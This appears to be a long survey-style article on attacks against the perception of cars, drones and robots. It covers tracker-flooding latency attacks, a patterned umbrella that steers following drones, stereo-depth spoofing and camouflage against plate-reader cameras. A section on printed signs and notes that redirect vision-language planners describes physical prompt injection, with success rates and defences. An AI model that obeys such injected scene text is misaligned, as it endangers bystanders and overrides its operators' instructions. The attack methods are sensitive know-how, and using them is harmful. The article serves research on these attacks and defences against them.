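Going from 20 tracks and 10 boxes to 2,000 tracks and 500 boxes raises the number of comparisons the tracker makes from 200 to a million. It also raises the upper limit on the pairing step's computation by a factor of a million. The pairing step rarely comes close to that limit, but the computation it needs still rises quickly.

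### How false objects accumulate

Trackers keep lost tracks so that a pedestrian who walks behind a parked van still has the same track, with a known speed, when they come out the other side. A common setting for $R$ is 30 frames, or one second at 30 frames per second.

When false boxes appear in a new place in every frame, the tracker accumulates lost tracks. In the following example, the detector passes on at most five boxes per frame, all of them false, and the tracker deletes a track after four frames without a match.

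| Frame | Tracks from earlier frames | Boxes in this frame | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 75 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| 6 | 20 | 5 | 100 |

The detector never exceeds its limit of five boxes per frame, yet the tracker's work keeps growing until old tracks expire as fast as new ones start. *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses the same limits in an example and compares the result to a street with two pedestrians, where the tracker makes four comparisons. In general, if the detector passes on at most $D$ boxes per frame and the tracker has a memory of $R$ frames, the number of tracks can approach $R \times D$ and the number of comparisons per frame $R \times D^2$. A limit of 500 boxes and a memory of 30 frames would allow 15,000 tracks and 7.5 million comparisons per frame.

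### SlowTrack on desktop computers and on a Jetson

*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents the first latency attack on a whole camera pipeline, from detector to tracker. The attack alters the video digitally in two stages. First, it makes false objects appear in one region of the picture after another to start as many tracks as possible. Then it makes each group reappear shortly before the tracker would delete that group's tracks. The attacker needs the detector's weights but not the tracker's exact settings.

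Ma and colleagues tested four pipelines on two collections of street video and three desktop graphics processors (GPUs). On average, the tracking stage became 453.8 times slower and the whole pipeline 28.4 times slower. The large gap between the two figures arises because tracking normally takes only a small part of the total time. If a stage takes a fraction $f$ of the normal time and an attack makes it $k$ times slower, the whole pipeline slows by the factor

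$$S = 1 + f(k-1)$$

The published figures are increases over the normal time, so they correspond to $k-1$ and $S-1$. Dividing 28.4 by 453.8 gives $f \approx 0.06$, which suggests that tracking took about 6% of the time before the attack.

That 6% is only illustrative, because it is a ratio of two averages and the individual pipelines differ widely. The same calculation gives 1.6% for the FairMOT tracker on one video collection and GPU, and 44% for BoT-SORT on another. The calculation also attributes all the added time to tracking, although the false boxes slow suppression a little too.

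To study the effect on driving, Ma and colleagues added the delays to Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. In one scenario another car changed lanes in front of the simulated car, and in the other the two cars met at a junction with a stop sign. With ten runs for each pipeline and scenario, the car crashed in 95% of runs on average. It crashed in about 30% with earlier latency attacks and never without an attack. (The paper's introduction gives 70% for SlowTrack, but the individual results average 95%.)

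The simulation included only the delay, not the false objects that would cause it. A real car that suddenly perceived dozens of obstacles might brake before it hit anything. Some of the same researchers later raised this possibility and designed their next attack to produce fewer false tracks. The 95% therefore measures the effect of a delay of that length on Apollo, and the full attack could have a smaller effect.

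In *TrackShield*, Gu and colleagues repeated the attack on a Jetson AGX Orin, an Nvidia computer for robots and vehicles. The average number of tracks rose from 20.5 to 1,677.7, and tracking time rose from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds. The whole pipeline took about 4.5 times as long as usual, which implies a rise from roughly 39 to 176 milliseconds. This is far less than a 28-fold slowdown, but every frame missed a 50-millisecond deadline that no frame had missed without the attack.

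The test favoured the attacker by placing no limit on how much the pixels could change. Even so, the attack multiplied the number of tracks by 82 to 201 on only six of the seven street videos. On the seventh, which started with the most tracks, the number rose from 41.5 to 50.2.

The attack also reduced the tracker's accuracy from 57.19 to 1.08 on a standard score where 100 is perfect, according to the survey of latency attacks by Gu and colleagues. A monitor that checks whether tracks are plausible would therefore have a good chance of detecting the attack.

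### Projecting false objects into the street

SlowTrack assumes the attacker can change the picture after the camera has taken it. Two later attacks use a projector to shine patterns onto walls, vehicles and roads, so the camera itself captures the false objects.

DetStorm, an attack by Muller and colleagues, divides the scene into zones such as "road" or "car" and projects a pattern suited to each. The team carried out 34 attacks outdoors against a self-driving research vehicle, 15 in daylight. For safety, they recorded the video while driving and timed the pipeline later, with the vehicle stationary. The recordings also let them replay the same attacks on other hardware.

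| Hardware | Normal time (s) | Average under attack (s) | Longest under attack (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano | 0.13 | 7.17 | 8.1 |
| Jetson TX2 | 0.11 | 3.2 | 6.05 |
| RTX 2080 Ti (in the vehicle) | 0.062 | 1.79 | 3.0 |
| RTX 3070 | 0.035 | 0.175 | 0.6 |
| RTX 3080 | 0.013 | 0.175 | 0.56 |

The 8.1-second delay emphasised in the paper comes from the Jetson Nano, a small board that few engineers would choose to control a car. In simulations with the driving software Autoware, collisions began at a delay of 0.27 seconds. The average delays on the two newer GPUs are below 0.27 seconds, but the longest are well above it.

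However, a faster GPU is not dependable protection. In *SlowPerception*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) projected patterns in two parking-lot scenarios and measured delays of 0.8 to 5.7 seconds, with an average of 2.5 seconds, across three trackers and three desktop computers. About 99% of the delay came from tracking. A computer with an RTX 3090 still took 1.3 to 1.5 seconds with the same detector and tracker types as in the DetStorm tests. One likely reason is that SlowPerception specifically targets the number of tracks, and trackers often run on the main processor, where a better GPU does not help.

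When adapted for a projector, SlowTrack caused an average delay of only about 0.28 seconds, because its strategy uses one part of the picture at a time and a projector has few usable surfaces. SlowPerception instead varies the shape of the false boxes, so the tracker treats each new set as new objects.

When Ma and colleagues fed the delays from SlowPerception into two driving simulators, the car hit another vehicle or ran a stop sign in 97% of runs. As with SlowTrack, the simulated car received only the delay, not false objects. Neither projector study tested a moving car that had to react to the attack in real time.

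Both projector attacks mainly assume that the attacker knows the detector's weights. SlowPerception barely worked when the attacker didn't know them. A pattern built for the detector YOLOv5 produced total times of 0.02 and 0.03 seconds on the older versions YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, which is close to normal. Ma and colleagues report better transfer when they built a pattern for several detectors at once, but it caused long delays only on detectors in that group. A pattern built for YOLOv4 and YOLOv5 caused almost no delay on YOLOv3.

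If cars share sensor data by radio, an attacker may also be able to deliver the attack through that data. In a test on real vehicles, *CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) sent manipulated data from one vehicle to another and raised the processing time for a frame above three seconds.

### Detectors without suppression

Some recent detectors learn to produce one box per object and do not need suppression. Their computing time is fixed, so a flood of false boxes cannot slow them. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested whether the flood would instead slow the tracker that receives the boxes. They attacked three such detectors on a Jetson AGX Orin by digitally adding a fixed pattern to every frame, using one pattern for each detector.

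The detectors' running time stayed within 1% of normal. The effect on the whole pipeline depended on how much the attacker could change each pixel. When each pixel could change by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, a standard limit for changes that people hardly notice, pipelines using the ByteTrack tracker took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long as usual. None of their frames missed the 33-millisecond deadline.

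With image changes limited to 32 levels and one particular detector, the slowdown reached 6.9 times for ByteTrack, which missed 62% of its deadlines. It reached 13.5 times for another tracker, OC-SORT, which missed all of its deadlines. Removing suppression therefore moves the vulnerability rather than eliminating it, but to benefit, the attacker has to alter the image heavily, which makes the changes much easier to see.

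Another tracker in the same tests, BoT-SORT, often missed its deadlines even when the attack barely slowed it. It can first estimate how the camera itself has moved, which takes a long time whatever the picture contains. Combined with RT-DETR, the slowest of the three detectors, it missed 85% of its deadlines under the small attack, though it ran only 6% slower than normal. Most of those misses had little to do with the attack, since the same pipeline already missed 70% with half the pixel budget and a 1% slowdown. ByteTrack could run 47% slower and still meet its deadlines because it normally finished with time to spare.

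### The EVADE re-evaluation

Much of the evidence for latency attacks comes from the people who designed them. *Latency NMS Attacks*, by Monteuuis and colleagues, independently tests attacks that overload non-maximum suppression (NMS). Its evaluation framework, EVADE, covered the four attacks of this kind that had public code, including *Overload* (2023), which had reported that a single image could take ten times as long as usual to process. The team tried the attacks on 15 YOLO models, in three file formats and with 8-bit quantization, and examined seven hardware platforms.

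They could not reproduce the claimed delays. The delays they did find were short enough for the later stages to tolerate, and they concluded that these attacks in their current form are "just fantasy".

In the survey by Gu and colleagues, an attack built for one YOLO version or size did not work on another, so the attacker has to know the exact model. Two of the attacks use a single pattern for all pictures, and these failed on pictures from a different dataset, even if both datasets showed road traffic. The attacks still worked after conversion to another file format, and *Overload* also worked on 8-bit models, which is further evidence that quantization is a weak defence.

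For a car, the most important result is that the delay depends on the hardware that runs suppression. Monteuuis and colleagues measured how long suppression takes on each platform for different numbers of boxes, then calculated how many boxes would use up a time limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds. When suppression runs on a GPU, no attack could produce enough boxes to reach the limit. YOLOv5 passes on at most 25,000 boxes and YOLOv8 at most 8,000. On a CPU, 25,000 boxes could delay the result by two seconds, while 8,000 kept the delay under half a second.

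The hardware result is limited because it is a calculation from artificial box counts, and nobody ran each attack on each platform. A limit of 100 milliseconds is also generous for a camera that delivers a frame every 33 milliseconds, since an attack could make the system miss several frame deadlines and still count as harmless. Saying that suppression "runs on a GPU" can also be ambiguous. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) describes a version that calculates the overlaps on the GPU but removes the boxes on the main processor, with a data transfer for every box.

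EVADE also covers only one family of detectors and does not measure how long the tracker takes to run. It leaves out DetStorm because no public code was available, although Monteuuis co-wrote the DetStorm paper. Monteuuis and colleagues argue that DetStorm shares the weaknesses of an earlier attack, but they did not test this.

Judging by EVADE, an attack on suppression alone is unlikely to endanger a car with a modern detector and a GPU. EVADE provides much less evidence about attacks on the tracker, which caused nearly all the delay in SlowPerception. Both studies indicate that an attacker who does not know the exact detector will probably fail. This is the strongest reason to doubt that a stranger with a projector could stop a random car's perception today. Someone who has extracted the weights from a car of the same model would not face that obstacle.

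### How much delay a car can afford

A car travelling at speed $v$ that brakes at a steady rate $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. If a pedestrian first becomes visible at distance $d$, the time available for everything that happens before braking is

$$t_{\max} = \frac{d - v^2/2a}{v}$$

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) and braking at 7 m/s² needs 13.8 metres to stop. If a pedestrian becomes visible at 30 metres, the car has 16.2 metres, or about 1.17 seconds, before it must be braking at that rate. Camera capture, detection, tracking, the decision to brake and the build-up of brake pressure must all fit within that time.

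Suppose that everything except perception takes 0.5 seconds. The measured delays then lead to very different outcomes:

| Source of the perception time | Perception time (s) | Outcome at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Orin, no attack | 0.04 | stops 8.7 m before the pedestrian |
| Jetson AGX Orin, SlowTrack | 0.18 | stops 6.8 m before the pedestrian |
| RTX 3070, longest DetStorm delay | 0.60 | stops 0.9 m before the pedestrian |
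| RTX 2080 Ti, SlowTrack with the tracker SORT | 1.08 | hits the pedestrian at 32 km/h |
| Average SlowPerception delay | 2.5 | hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h |

In this example, the attack that made the Jetson miss every deadline adds less than two metres to the car's stopping distance. At 60 km/h, however, the stopping budget shrinks to 0.61 seconds. The car still stops in time without an attack, but with the same attack it hits the pedestrian at about 14 km/h. At 70 km/h the budget is 0.15 seconds, and the car cannot stop in time even without an attack.

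The table is based on a delay that affects only one frame. If the computer processes every frame in order, delays add up. With a camera that delivers 20 frames per second and a pipeline that needs 176 milliseconds per frame, the result for the sixth frame is already 0.8 seconds old, and a car travelling at 50 km/h cannot stop in time for a pedestrian who first appears in that frame. A pipeline that skips old frames and takes the newest one avoids this. Its results are never more than about 0.35 seconds old, and the car stops in time.

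A slow model causes the system to fail if its result arrives too late for the car to avoid harm and no fallback has acted by then. Gu and colleagues note in their survey that an existing cap or timeout may limit the delay. But the delay can also spread when several programs share a processor, so an overloaded tracker could hold up the planning software even if planning has no extra work to do.

### Limiting the work

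The most direct defence is a work budget, a fixed cap on the work admitted to a stage. Capping the stage's output instead would be too late, because the stage would already have done the work.

One widely used version of suppression, from the company Ultralytics, has both kinds of cap. It accepts up to 30,000 boxes, compares them and then passes on at most 300. In the EVADE tests, lowering the second limit from 300 to 10 cut the output under attack from between 152 and 300 boxes to between 6 and 8. This looks like a successful defence, but as Gu and colleagues point out in their survey, suppression still had to compare all the boxes it had accepted. The lower limit protects only the tracker that comes next. Even there the protection is partial, because the tracker's memory can fill up over many frames while each frame stays within the limit. (Caps of this kind also apply to slowdowns with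 other causes, such as corrupted weights.)

A tight cap on the number of boxes that reach the tracker also discards detections from ordinary images. In the TrackFlood tests, Gu and colleagues found that a limit of ten boxes reduced the slowdown with RT-DETR from 1.08× to 1.01×, but let through only 42% of the detections on ordinary images. With a detector that reports fewer objects, the same limit let through 95% and reduced the slowdown from 1.17× to 1.10×. An attacker who knows about the limit could also give the false boxes higher scores, so that a real pedestrian's box is dropped.

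TrackShield adds protection inside the tracker. It limits how many new tracks can start when the workload looks abnormal, deletes young or poorly matched tracks if the problem lasts, and always caps the number of tracks and boxes in each comparison. On the Jetson, the caps allowed at most 564 comparisons per frame. Tests with parts of the system switched off show how much each contributes:

| Protection during the attack | Average tracks | Tracking time (ms) | Frames over 50 ms |
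|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,677.7 | 139.90 | 100% |
| Limits on new tracks, and deletion | 365.0 | 44.18 | 100% |
| Caps on comparisons only | 489.7 | 12.62 | 79.6% |
| All three | 1.8 | 6.27 | 0.7% |

Only the caps on comparisons provide a guarantee, and it limits the number of comparisons, not the time they take. Tracks left out by a cap stay in memory, and the tracker still has to predict their positions and sort them, which is why most frames were late with the caps alone. The caps were also based on attack-free frames of the same video, so they suited that street well, but a busier crossing could exceed them without any attack.

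Deleting tracks kept the tracker on time almost always, but it also removed the tracks of real objects. The normal scene had about 20 tracks, and the protected tracker kept fewer than two. While deletion is active, it removes every new track, real or false. In a separate replay of 400 attacked frames, deletion was active in 341 and removed all 1,361 tracks that started in them. A pedestrian who stepped into the road during those frames would have had no lasting track. A car with this protection should therefore treat active deletion as a loss of perception and slow down, even when the tracker is on time.

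## Steering drones and robots through their cameras

A drone that follows a person keeps its distance by keeping the tracker's box around that person the same size, so an attacker who can change the box's size can move the drone. Flooding the tracker with false boxes, as in the attacks on cars, gains an attacker little because the drone has only one object to track.

### Distance from the size of a box

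To start tracking, the user draws a box around a person on the controller's screen. The drone stores that part of the picture, and a neural network searches every new frame for the region that most resembles it. A conventional control program then turns the drone to keep the box in the centre of the frame, and flies it forwards or backwards to keep the box at its original size. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, call this use of box size the most widely adopted method of distance control in current systems. Police forces, border guards, people filming themselves and stalkers all use such drones, so the "attacker" may be someone defending themselves.

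The method relies on things looking smaller from further away. A person of height $s$ at distance $d$ appears $p$ pixels tall, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels:

$$p = \frac{f s}{d}$$

The control program has no way to distinguish a person who has walked away from a box that has shrunk for some other reason. Suppose the drone starts at distance $d_0$ and the network then locks onto something smaller, of height $a$. The drone flies forward until that smaller thing appears as tall as the person did at the start, which happens at

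$$d = d_0 \cdot \frac{a}{s}$$

If the person is 1.7 metres tall, the drone starts at 12 metres and the smaller thing is a printed figure 0.4 metres tall, the drone stops at 2.8 metres. To bring it within half a metre, the tracked part would have to be only 7 centimetres tall. An attacker who wants a collision therefore needs a pattern on which the tracked part keeps getting smaller as the drone approaches. The table gives the distance at which a real person would produce the same box:

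| Real distance | Printed figure, always 0.4 m tall | Tracked part that shrinks in proportion to the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 51 m | 51 m |
| 6 m | 25.5 m | 51 m |
| 3 m | 12.8 m | 51 m |
| 2.8 m | 12 m (the drone stops) | 51 m (the drone keeps coming) |

### The patterned umbrella

Xie and colleagues printed both kinds of pattern on umbrellas. A person can carry an umbrella folded, open it when a drone appears, and hide behind it, which leaves the tracker little else to lock onto. One of the fixed patterns resembles a small standing person. The progressive patterns contain smaller and smaller shapes, which the camera can make out only as it gets closer.

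The researchers first tested the umbrellas on a drone they had built, using four open tracking networks whose weights they knew. For safety, they carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, starting from seven distances between 6 and 12 metres and stopping when the tracking box had returned to its original size. The drone ended within half a metre of the umbrella in every run with the progressive patterns, which they tested this way on two of the networks, but in none with the fixed patterns. The paper also reports a 100% success rate for bringing the drone within nine metres, the range of a net gun, but the shortest starting distances were already inside that range.

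The researchers tested three commercial drones in ten real flights each, without access to the drones' networks. An observer walked alongside and estimated the distance from markers on the ground.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already inside | already inside | 60% |
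| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already inside | already inside | 80% |

Only the umbrella with the small standing person worked on these drones. The formula explains much of the difference between the drones. From 12 metres, the Mini 4 Pro comes within six metres if the tracked part is half as tall as the person, but reaches half a metre only if the part is one twenty-fourth as tall. For a drone that starts at two metres, a part one quarter as tall is enough to bring it to half a metre. Xie and colleagues also suspect that the two lighter drones lack a tracking check that the Mini 4 Pro has. With ten flights per drone, a rate of 60% has a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 88%.

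A screen recording from one Mini 4 Pro flight confirms the mechanism, showing the box shrink onto a small part of the umbrella while the drone flew forward at 5 metres per second and descended at 2.5. In separate demonstrations, the researchers caught a Mini 4 Pro with a net gun and knocked down a HoverAir with the umbrella itself.

An attacker could use a simpler method and print a photograph of themselves on the umbrella. In frame-by-frame tests on recorded video, these photographs scored 36%, compared with 54% for the progressive patterns. In a place that neither was prepared for, the scores were 27% and 62%, so the optimisation is most useful to an attacker who doesn't know where the drone will appear. The results for the commercial drones don't include a plain photograph, which might also have worked.

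Consumer drones typically follow people from up to 20 metres away, and the umbrellas worked over that range in recordings from a high-resolution phone camera. The experiments don't cover police drones with zoom lenses, which can follow a vehicle from kilometres away. Xie and colleagues informed both manufacturers before publication and mention no reply from either in their ethics statement.

### Checks for implausible movement

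Several published defences check whether tracking results are consistent over time and with other evidence. Xie and colleagues tested three of them against the umbrella, using recorded video and simulation rather than flights.

PercepGuard checks whether the bounding box has the shape and movement of a pedestrian. It raised an alarm in 61% of cases under the original attack, but in only 3% after the researchers adapted the pattern to produce a box with human proportions. VOGUES compares the box with the output of a separate person detector and with the pose of the body. Its alarm rate fell from 89% to 52% when the researchers adapted the attack. It also raised an alarm in 66% of cases with an ordinary umbrella, so an operator who acted on every alarm would often lose a target who was carrying one.

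VisionGuard monitors the drone's motion for sudden changes. In a simulator, it missed the attack at every alarm threshold tested, including some that caused false alarms during normal tracking. This test is weaker evidence than the other two because it used only one attacked flight and straight-line movement. The result is still plausible, because a slowly shrinking box looks the same as a person walking away, and the drone approaches smoothly, as its makers intended.

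### Errors inside a control loop

Unlike a classifier that labels separate photographs, a drone that misreads one image can affect the next, because its movements change what the camera captures. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of robot safety, *From bits to atoms*, that physical motion can therefore amplify a failure before anything corrects it.

The loop can also correct errors. Suppose the tracker draws the box too small in one frame of a 30-frame-per-second video. Even at 5 metres per second, the drone moves only 17 centimetres before the next frame, when the tracker draws the box at the right size and the control program backs the drone away. If the umbrella shrinks the box in every frame, the drone covers 11 metres in 2.2 seconds at that speed.

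A vehicle's movement can weaken or strengthen the attack. Many printed patterns stop working when the viewpoint changes, so a vehicle that reacts to one may soon escape its influence. With the progressive umbrella, however, each wrong movement sets up the next, because the camera captures the pattern in more detail and the tracked part gets smaller as the drone approaches. Interpreting an occasional frame correctly should only delay this attack, whereas a single correctly interpreted frame can defeat an attempt to hide a stop sign from a sign reader with memory.

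### Printed text taken as a command

Some newer robots use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. In the simpler arrangement, the model acts as a planner, outputting a command such as "stop" or "put the banana in the blue basket" that conventional software carries out. A vision-language-action model outputs the movements directly. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) defines such a model's inputs as one or more camera images, a written instruction and the robot's measurements of its own posture, and its output as one movement or a short series. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the same feedback as in the drone, in which altered actions change the scene that the model receives next.

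These models can read text in camera images, so an attacker can place written instructions in the camera's view. The strongest experiments with printed text have targeted planners rather than vision-language-action models. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) searched for the wording and colours of signs that would change a planner's command. They assumed an attacker who can query the model and knows its standing instructions but not its weights. They tested GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, and InternVL, a smaller open one.

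In their physical test, a second vehicle blocked a small robot car's path, so the correct command was to stop. The researchers printed signs, placed them on or beside the obstacle, and photographed the scene with the car's camera in different light and from different positions. They counted a success when the model's command was to proceed, so the percentages don't measure collisions. The table also includes tests on still images that the researchers had not used to design the signs.

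| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4% | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Real robot car, sign beside the obstacle | 4% | 93% | 17% | 42% |
| Street photographs, sign added by computer | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Simulated images, drone choosing a roof to land on | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Simulated images, drone looking for a police car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

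InternVL gave the attacker's preferred answer on a third of the street photographs even without the attacker's sign.

Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task as a closed loop in a flight simulator. Without a sign, the drone always chose the clear roof, but when a sign declared the debris-covered roof safe, the drone chose that one in 92% of runs. The attack kept working as the drone's height and angle changed during the approach, probably because a sign stays readable over a wide range of views, whereas an ordinary adversarial pattern depends on finer detail.

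Wording mattered most, but appearance also counted. In the landing test on GPT-4o, well-chosen words in plain black and white succeeded 26% of the time, and optimised colours raised this to 73%. Poorly chosen words in optimised colours succeeded 6% of the time. In one robot car test, GPT-4o's written reasoning included the risk of a collision, but the model still gave the command to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe.

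Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, examined why only some notes work. They put printed notes on a table where a robot arm was supposed to sort fruit and vegetables into baskets, photographed the table from above, and gave the photographs to three planners. They tested only the plans and did not move the arm. Generic labels such as "Default fruit basket" never changed the plan. Notes that claimed the authority of an operator or a safety rule succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on how the researchers had phrased the robot's task.

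More detailed instructions did not help. When the task specified which items belonged in which basket, notes that rewrote this rule succeeded in 38% of trials on Gemini, but they never succeeded when the task named only the item or the basket. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that stating a rule gives the attacker something to overwrite.

In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's written reasoning mentioned the note. The overall success rate is thus roughly the share of trials in which the model mentions the note, multiplied by how often it then complies:

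| Model | Mentions the note | Complies after mentioning it | Attack succeeds | With a warning to ignore text | With a second check of the plan | With text masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% | 6.7% | 4.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Masking, which covers all the text in the picture before the model receives it, was the only defence that stopped every attack on all three models. It suits a robot that never needs to read, but a robot that handles medicine has to read labels, and a car has to obey a road worker's handwritten sign. Burbano and colleagues see the same problem with accepting instructions only from known people, which is feasible in a household but not on a public street. Samarakoon and colleagues did not test notes designed to get past the defences,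 so the low figures for the warning and the second check may be optimistic.

Many other models have this weakness. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark in which misleading text in images lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26 percentage points. However, the benchmark measured recognition, not how drones or robots moved.

### Images that make a robot stop acting

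A robot can also fail by doing nothing. A vision-language-action model typically represents movements as symbols from a fixed list, one of which ends the sequence or means "do nothing". In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) altered images to make the model as likely as possible to output that symbol, whatever instruction the user gave.

The attack changed each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels. The altered images stopped SpatialVLA in 73% of cases, OpenVLA in 95% and π0 in 60%, while random noise of the same size had almost no effect on any of them. Images optimised against a single instruction stopped the models in only 20%, 17% and 2.5% of cases respectively, because the user's actual instruction was worded differently. Most of the attack's success came from optimising each image against 20 instructions at once.

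All of these tests used simulation benchmarks, and the attacker had the models' weights and could change the image after the camera captured it. The tests are therefore much weaker evidence of a practical threat than the umbrella flights. Wang and colleagues list real-world tests and attacks without access to the weights as future work.

Their argument about feedback is still worth taking seriously. An image change that causes a wrong movement can stop working, because the arm or camera moves and the change no longer fits the new view. If the robot stands still, its view stays the same and the attack can last. This argument would be most persuasive for a robot alone at a bench, because people walking through the scene or changes in light alter the view even when the robot doesn't move.

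Gu and colleagues treat such denial of action separately from latency attacks because it requires no extra computation. The model responds on time, but its output is to do nothing. A deadline monitor or a work budget would therefore miss it. Either could help against the attack studied in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026), in which text in the scene makes a robot's model reason for too long. To detect a frozen robot, a monitor has to check whether the task is progressing. This is difficult because a frozen robot looks much like one that has finished or is waiting.

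Stopping is also the usual fallback for a robot arm, and in many workplaces a frozen arm only delays work. Wang and colleagues point to worse cases, such as a surgical procedure that halts halfway or a vehicle that stops suddenly in traffic. Where standing still is dangerous, an attacker could cause harm just by triggering a fallback that stops the machine.

### Repeating stripes and stereo cameras

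A drone with a second, independent measurement of distance could notice that the person with the umbrella was much closer than the box implied. A stereo camera is a cheap way to get one. It has two lenses side by side, and a nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one. If the lenses are a distance $B$ apart and a point shifts by $\delta$ pixels, its distance is

$$d = \frac{f B}{\delta}$$

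To find the shift, a program takes a small patch from one image and looks for the best match along the same row of the other. On a repeating pattern, several places match. With two lenses 12 centimetres apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a surface at 12 metres shifts by 10 pixels. If the surface has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, shifts of 6 and 14 pixels match equally well, giving distances of 20 and 8.6 metres.

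In *Illusion of Depth* (September 2026), Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this to control the measured distance to a real obstacle. They trace the weakness to small effects of pixel sampling and camera calibration, which can influence the match the program picks. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or up to 12 metres closer.

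In a driving test with real equipment, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of the vehicle appear too close. At 40 km/h, the highest speed at which Bhupathiraju and colleagues demonstrated the attack in a simulator, a car covers 5.6 metres in half a second and needs about 9 metres to stop when it brakes hard. An obstacle 20 metres ahead that suddenly appeared to be 8 metres away would therefore seem too close to avoid by braking. Unnecessary hard braking mainly endangers the vehicles behind. Making an obstacle appear farther away is more dangerous to the car itself, which may then brake too late.

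The attack affected three neural networks that estimate depth and two classical matching algorithms that use no machine learning. Replacing the network with a conventional program therefore doesn't remove the weakness, because both have to match parts of one image to parts of the other. Earlier attacks had suggested this. *DoubleStar* (2021) used two light sources to make the matching program pair different bright spots and report an obstacle that wasn't there. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) put a scratched glass cover over one lens of an Intel RealSense stereo camera. A false surface appeared much closer than the real one even though the other lens was clean, so the second lens isn't a backup for the first.

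Stripes also occur by accident, so the problem extends beyond these attacks. The attack in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) needed a specially optimised camouflage texture to mislead stereo networks, but a fence already has a repeating pattern. "These things can also happen naturally," Sara Rampazzi, who led the research at the University of Florida, told the university. Even a manufacturer that considers deliberate attacks unlikely therefore has a reason to test its cameras on repeating patterns.

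Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and proposed comparing how well the competing matches fit, so that the system can detect and suppress doubtful depth values. This addresses ambiguous matches whether a fence or an attacker causes them. Suppressing those values leaves the vehicle without a distance for part of the scene, which the control software must then treat as unknown rather than empty.

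## Roadside plate readers and fleets that share one model

In August 2026, Bill Swearingen, founder of SIXCYBER, wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a Flock camera at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. Flock Safety makes roadside plate readers, which photograph passing vehicles so that police can check the plates against their databases. The camera recorded the Yaris, but its detection software logged nothing, according to Cluley (2026), in *An "invisible" car?*

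This hiding attack on a commercial product reportedly worked, whereas most hiding attacks on production cars had failed, but the published evidence is thin. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that Swearingen had run about 31 million tests over the past year. Those tests tried candidate patterns against detection software, so the number doesn't measure how often a wrapped car escapes a real camera. Swearingen also said his patterns had defeated all 11 open-source detection programs he tried, some of them used in systems associated with Flock. Different patterns may have defeated different programs, since he explains in Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) that a pattern that beats one model often fails on others, and that he is still looking for one that works on many.

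Cluley does not say how many times the car passed the camera, or at what speeds and distances. If it made only one pass, an attack that works one time in twenty could have produced the same result. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns offline so that camera makers cannot train on them, and Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* notes that his published material contains little technical detail. The missing patterns and details make it hard for anyone else to repeat the test. Neither Cluley nor Jalopnik quotes a reply from Flock.

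### Covering the windows

Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* describes a video by Donut Media, the YouTube channel that helped wrap the Yaris. TechSpot mentioned in August that such a video was coming, so it probably shows the same test rather than an independent repeat. It adds a comparison with the unwrapped car, which the camera identified as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. According to Swearingen, the camera saves a photograph only if its confidence is at least 75%.

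The camera still detected the Yaris when the pattern covered only the bodywork, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows. Drivers who can't see out of the side windows endanger other people, and people can very easily recognise the wrapped car. Carscoops calls the result an impractical proof of concept, which seems fair.

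Cluley reports that the camera made a recording but no log entry, while Carscoops reports that the camera did not trigger. Both accounts could be true, because a later teardown found that these cameras store short video clips separately from still photographs.

The teardown also found that a typical passing vehicle generates about 28 images. If each image were an independent chance to detect the car, a pattern that worked 90% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of hiding the car in all 28, by the same calculation as for sign readers with memory. The images are correlated, so the attacker's true odds are probably better, and the number of chances before the camera triggers may not be 28.

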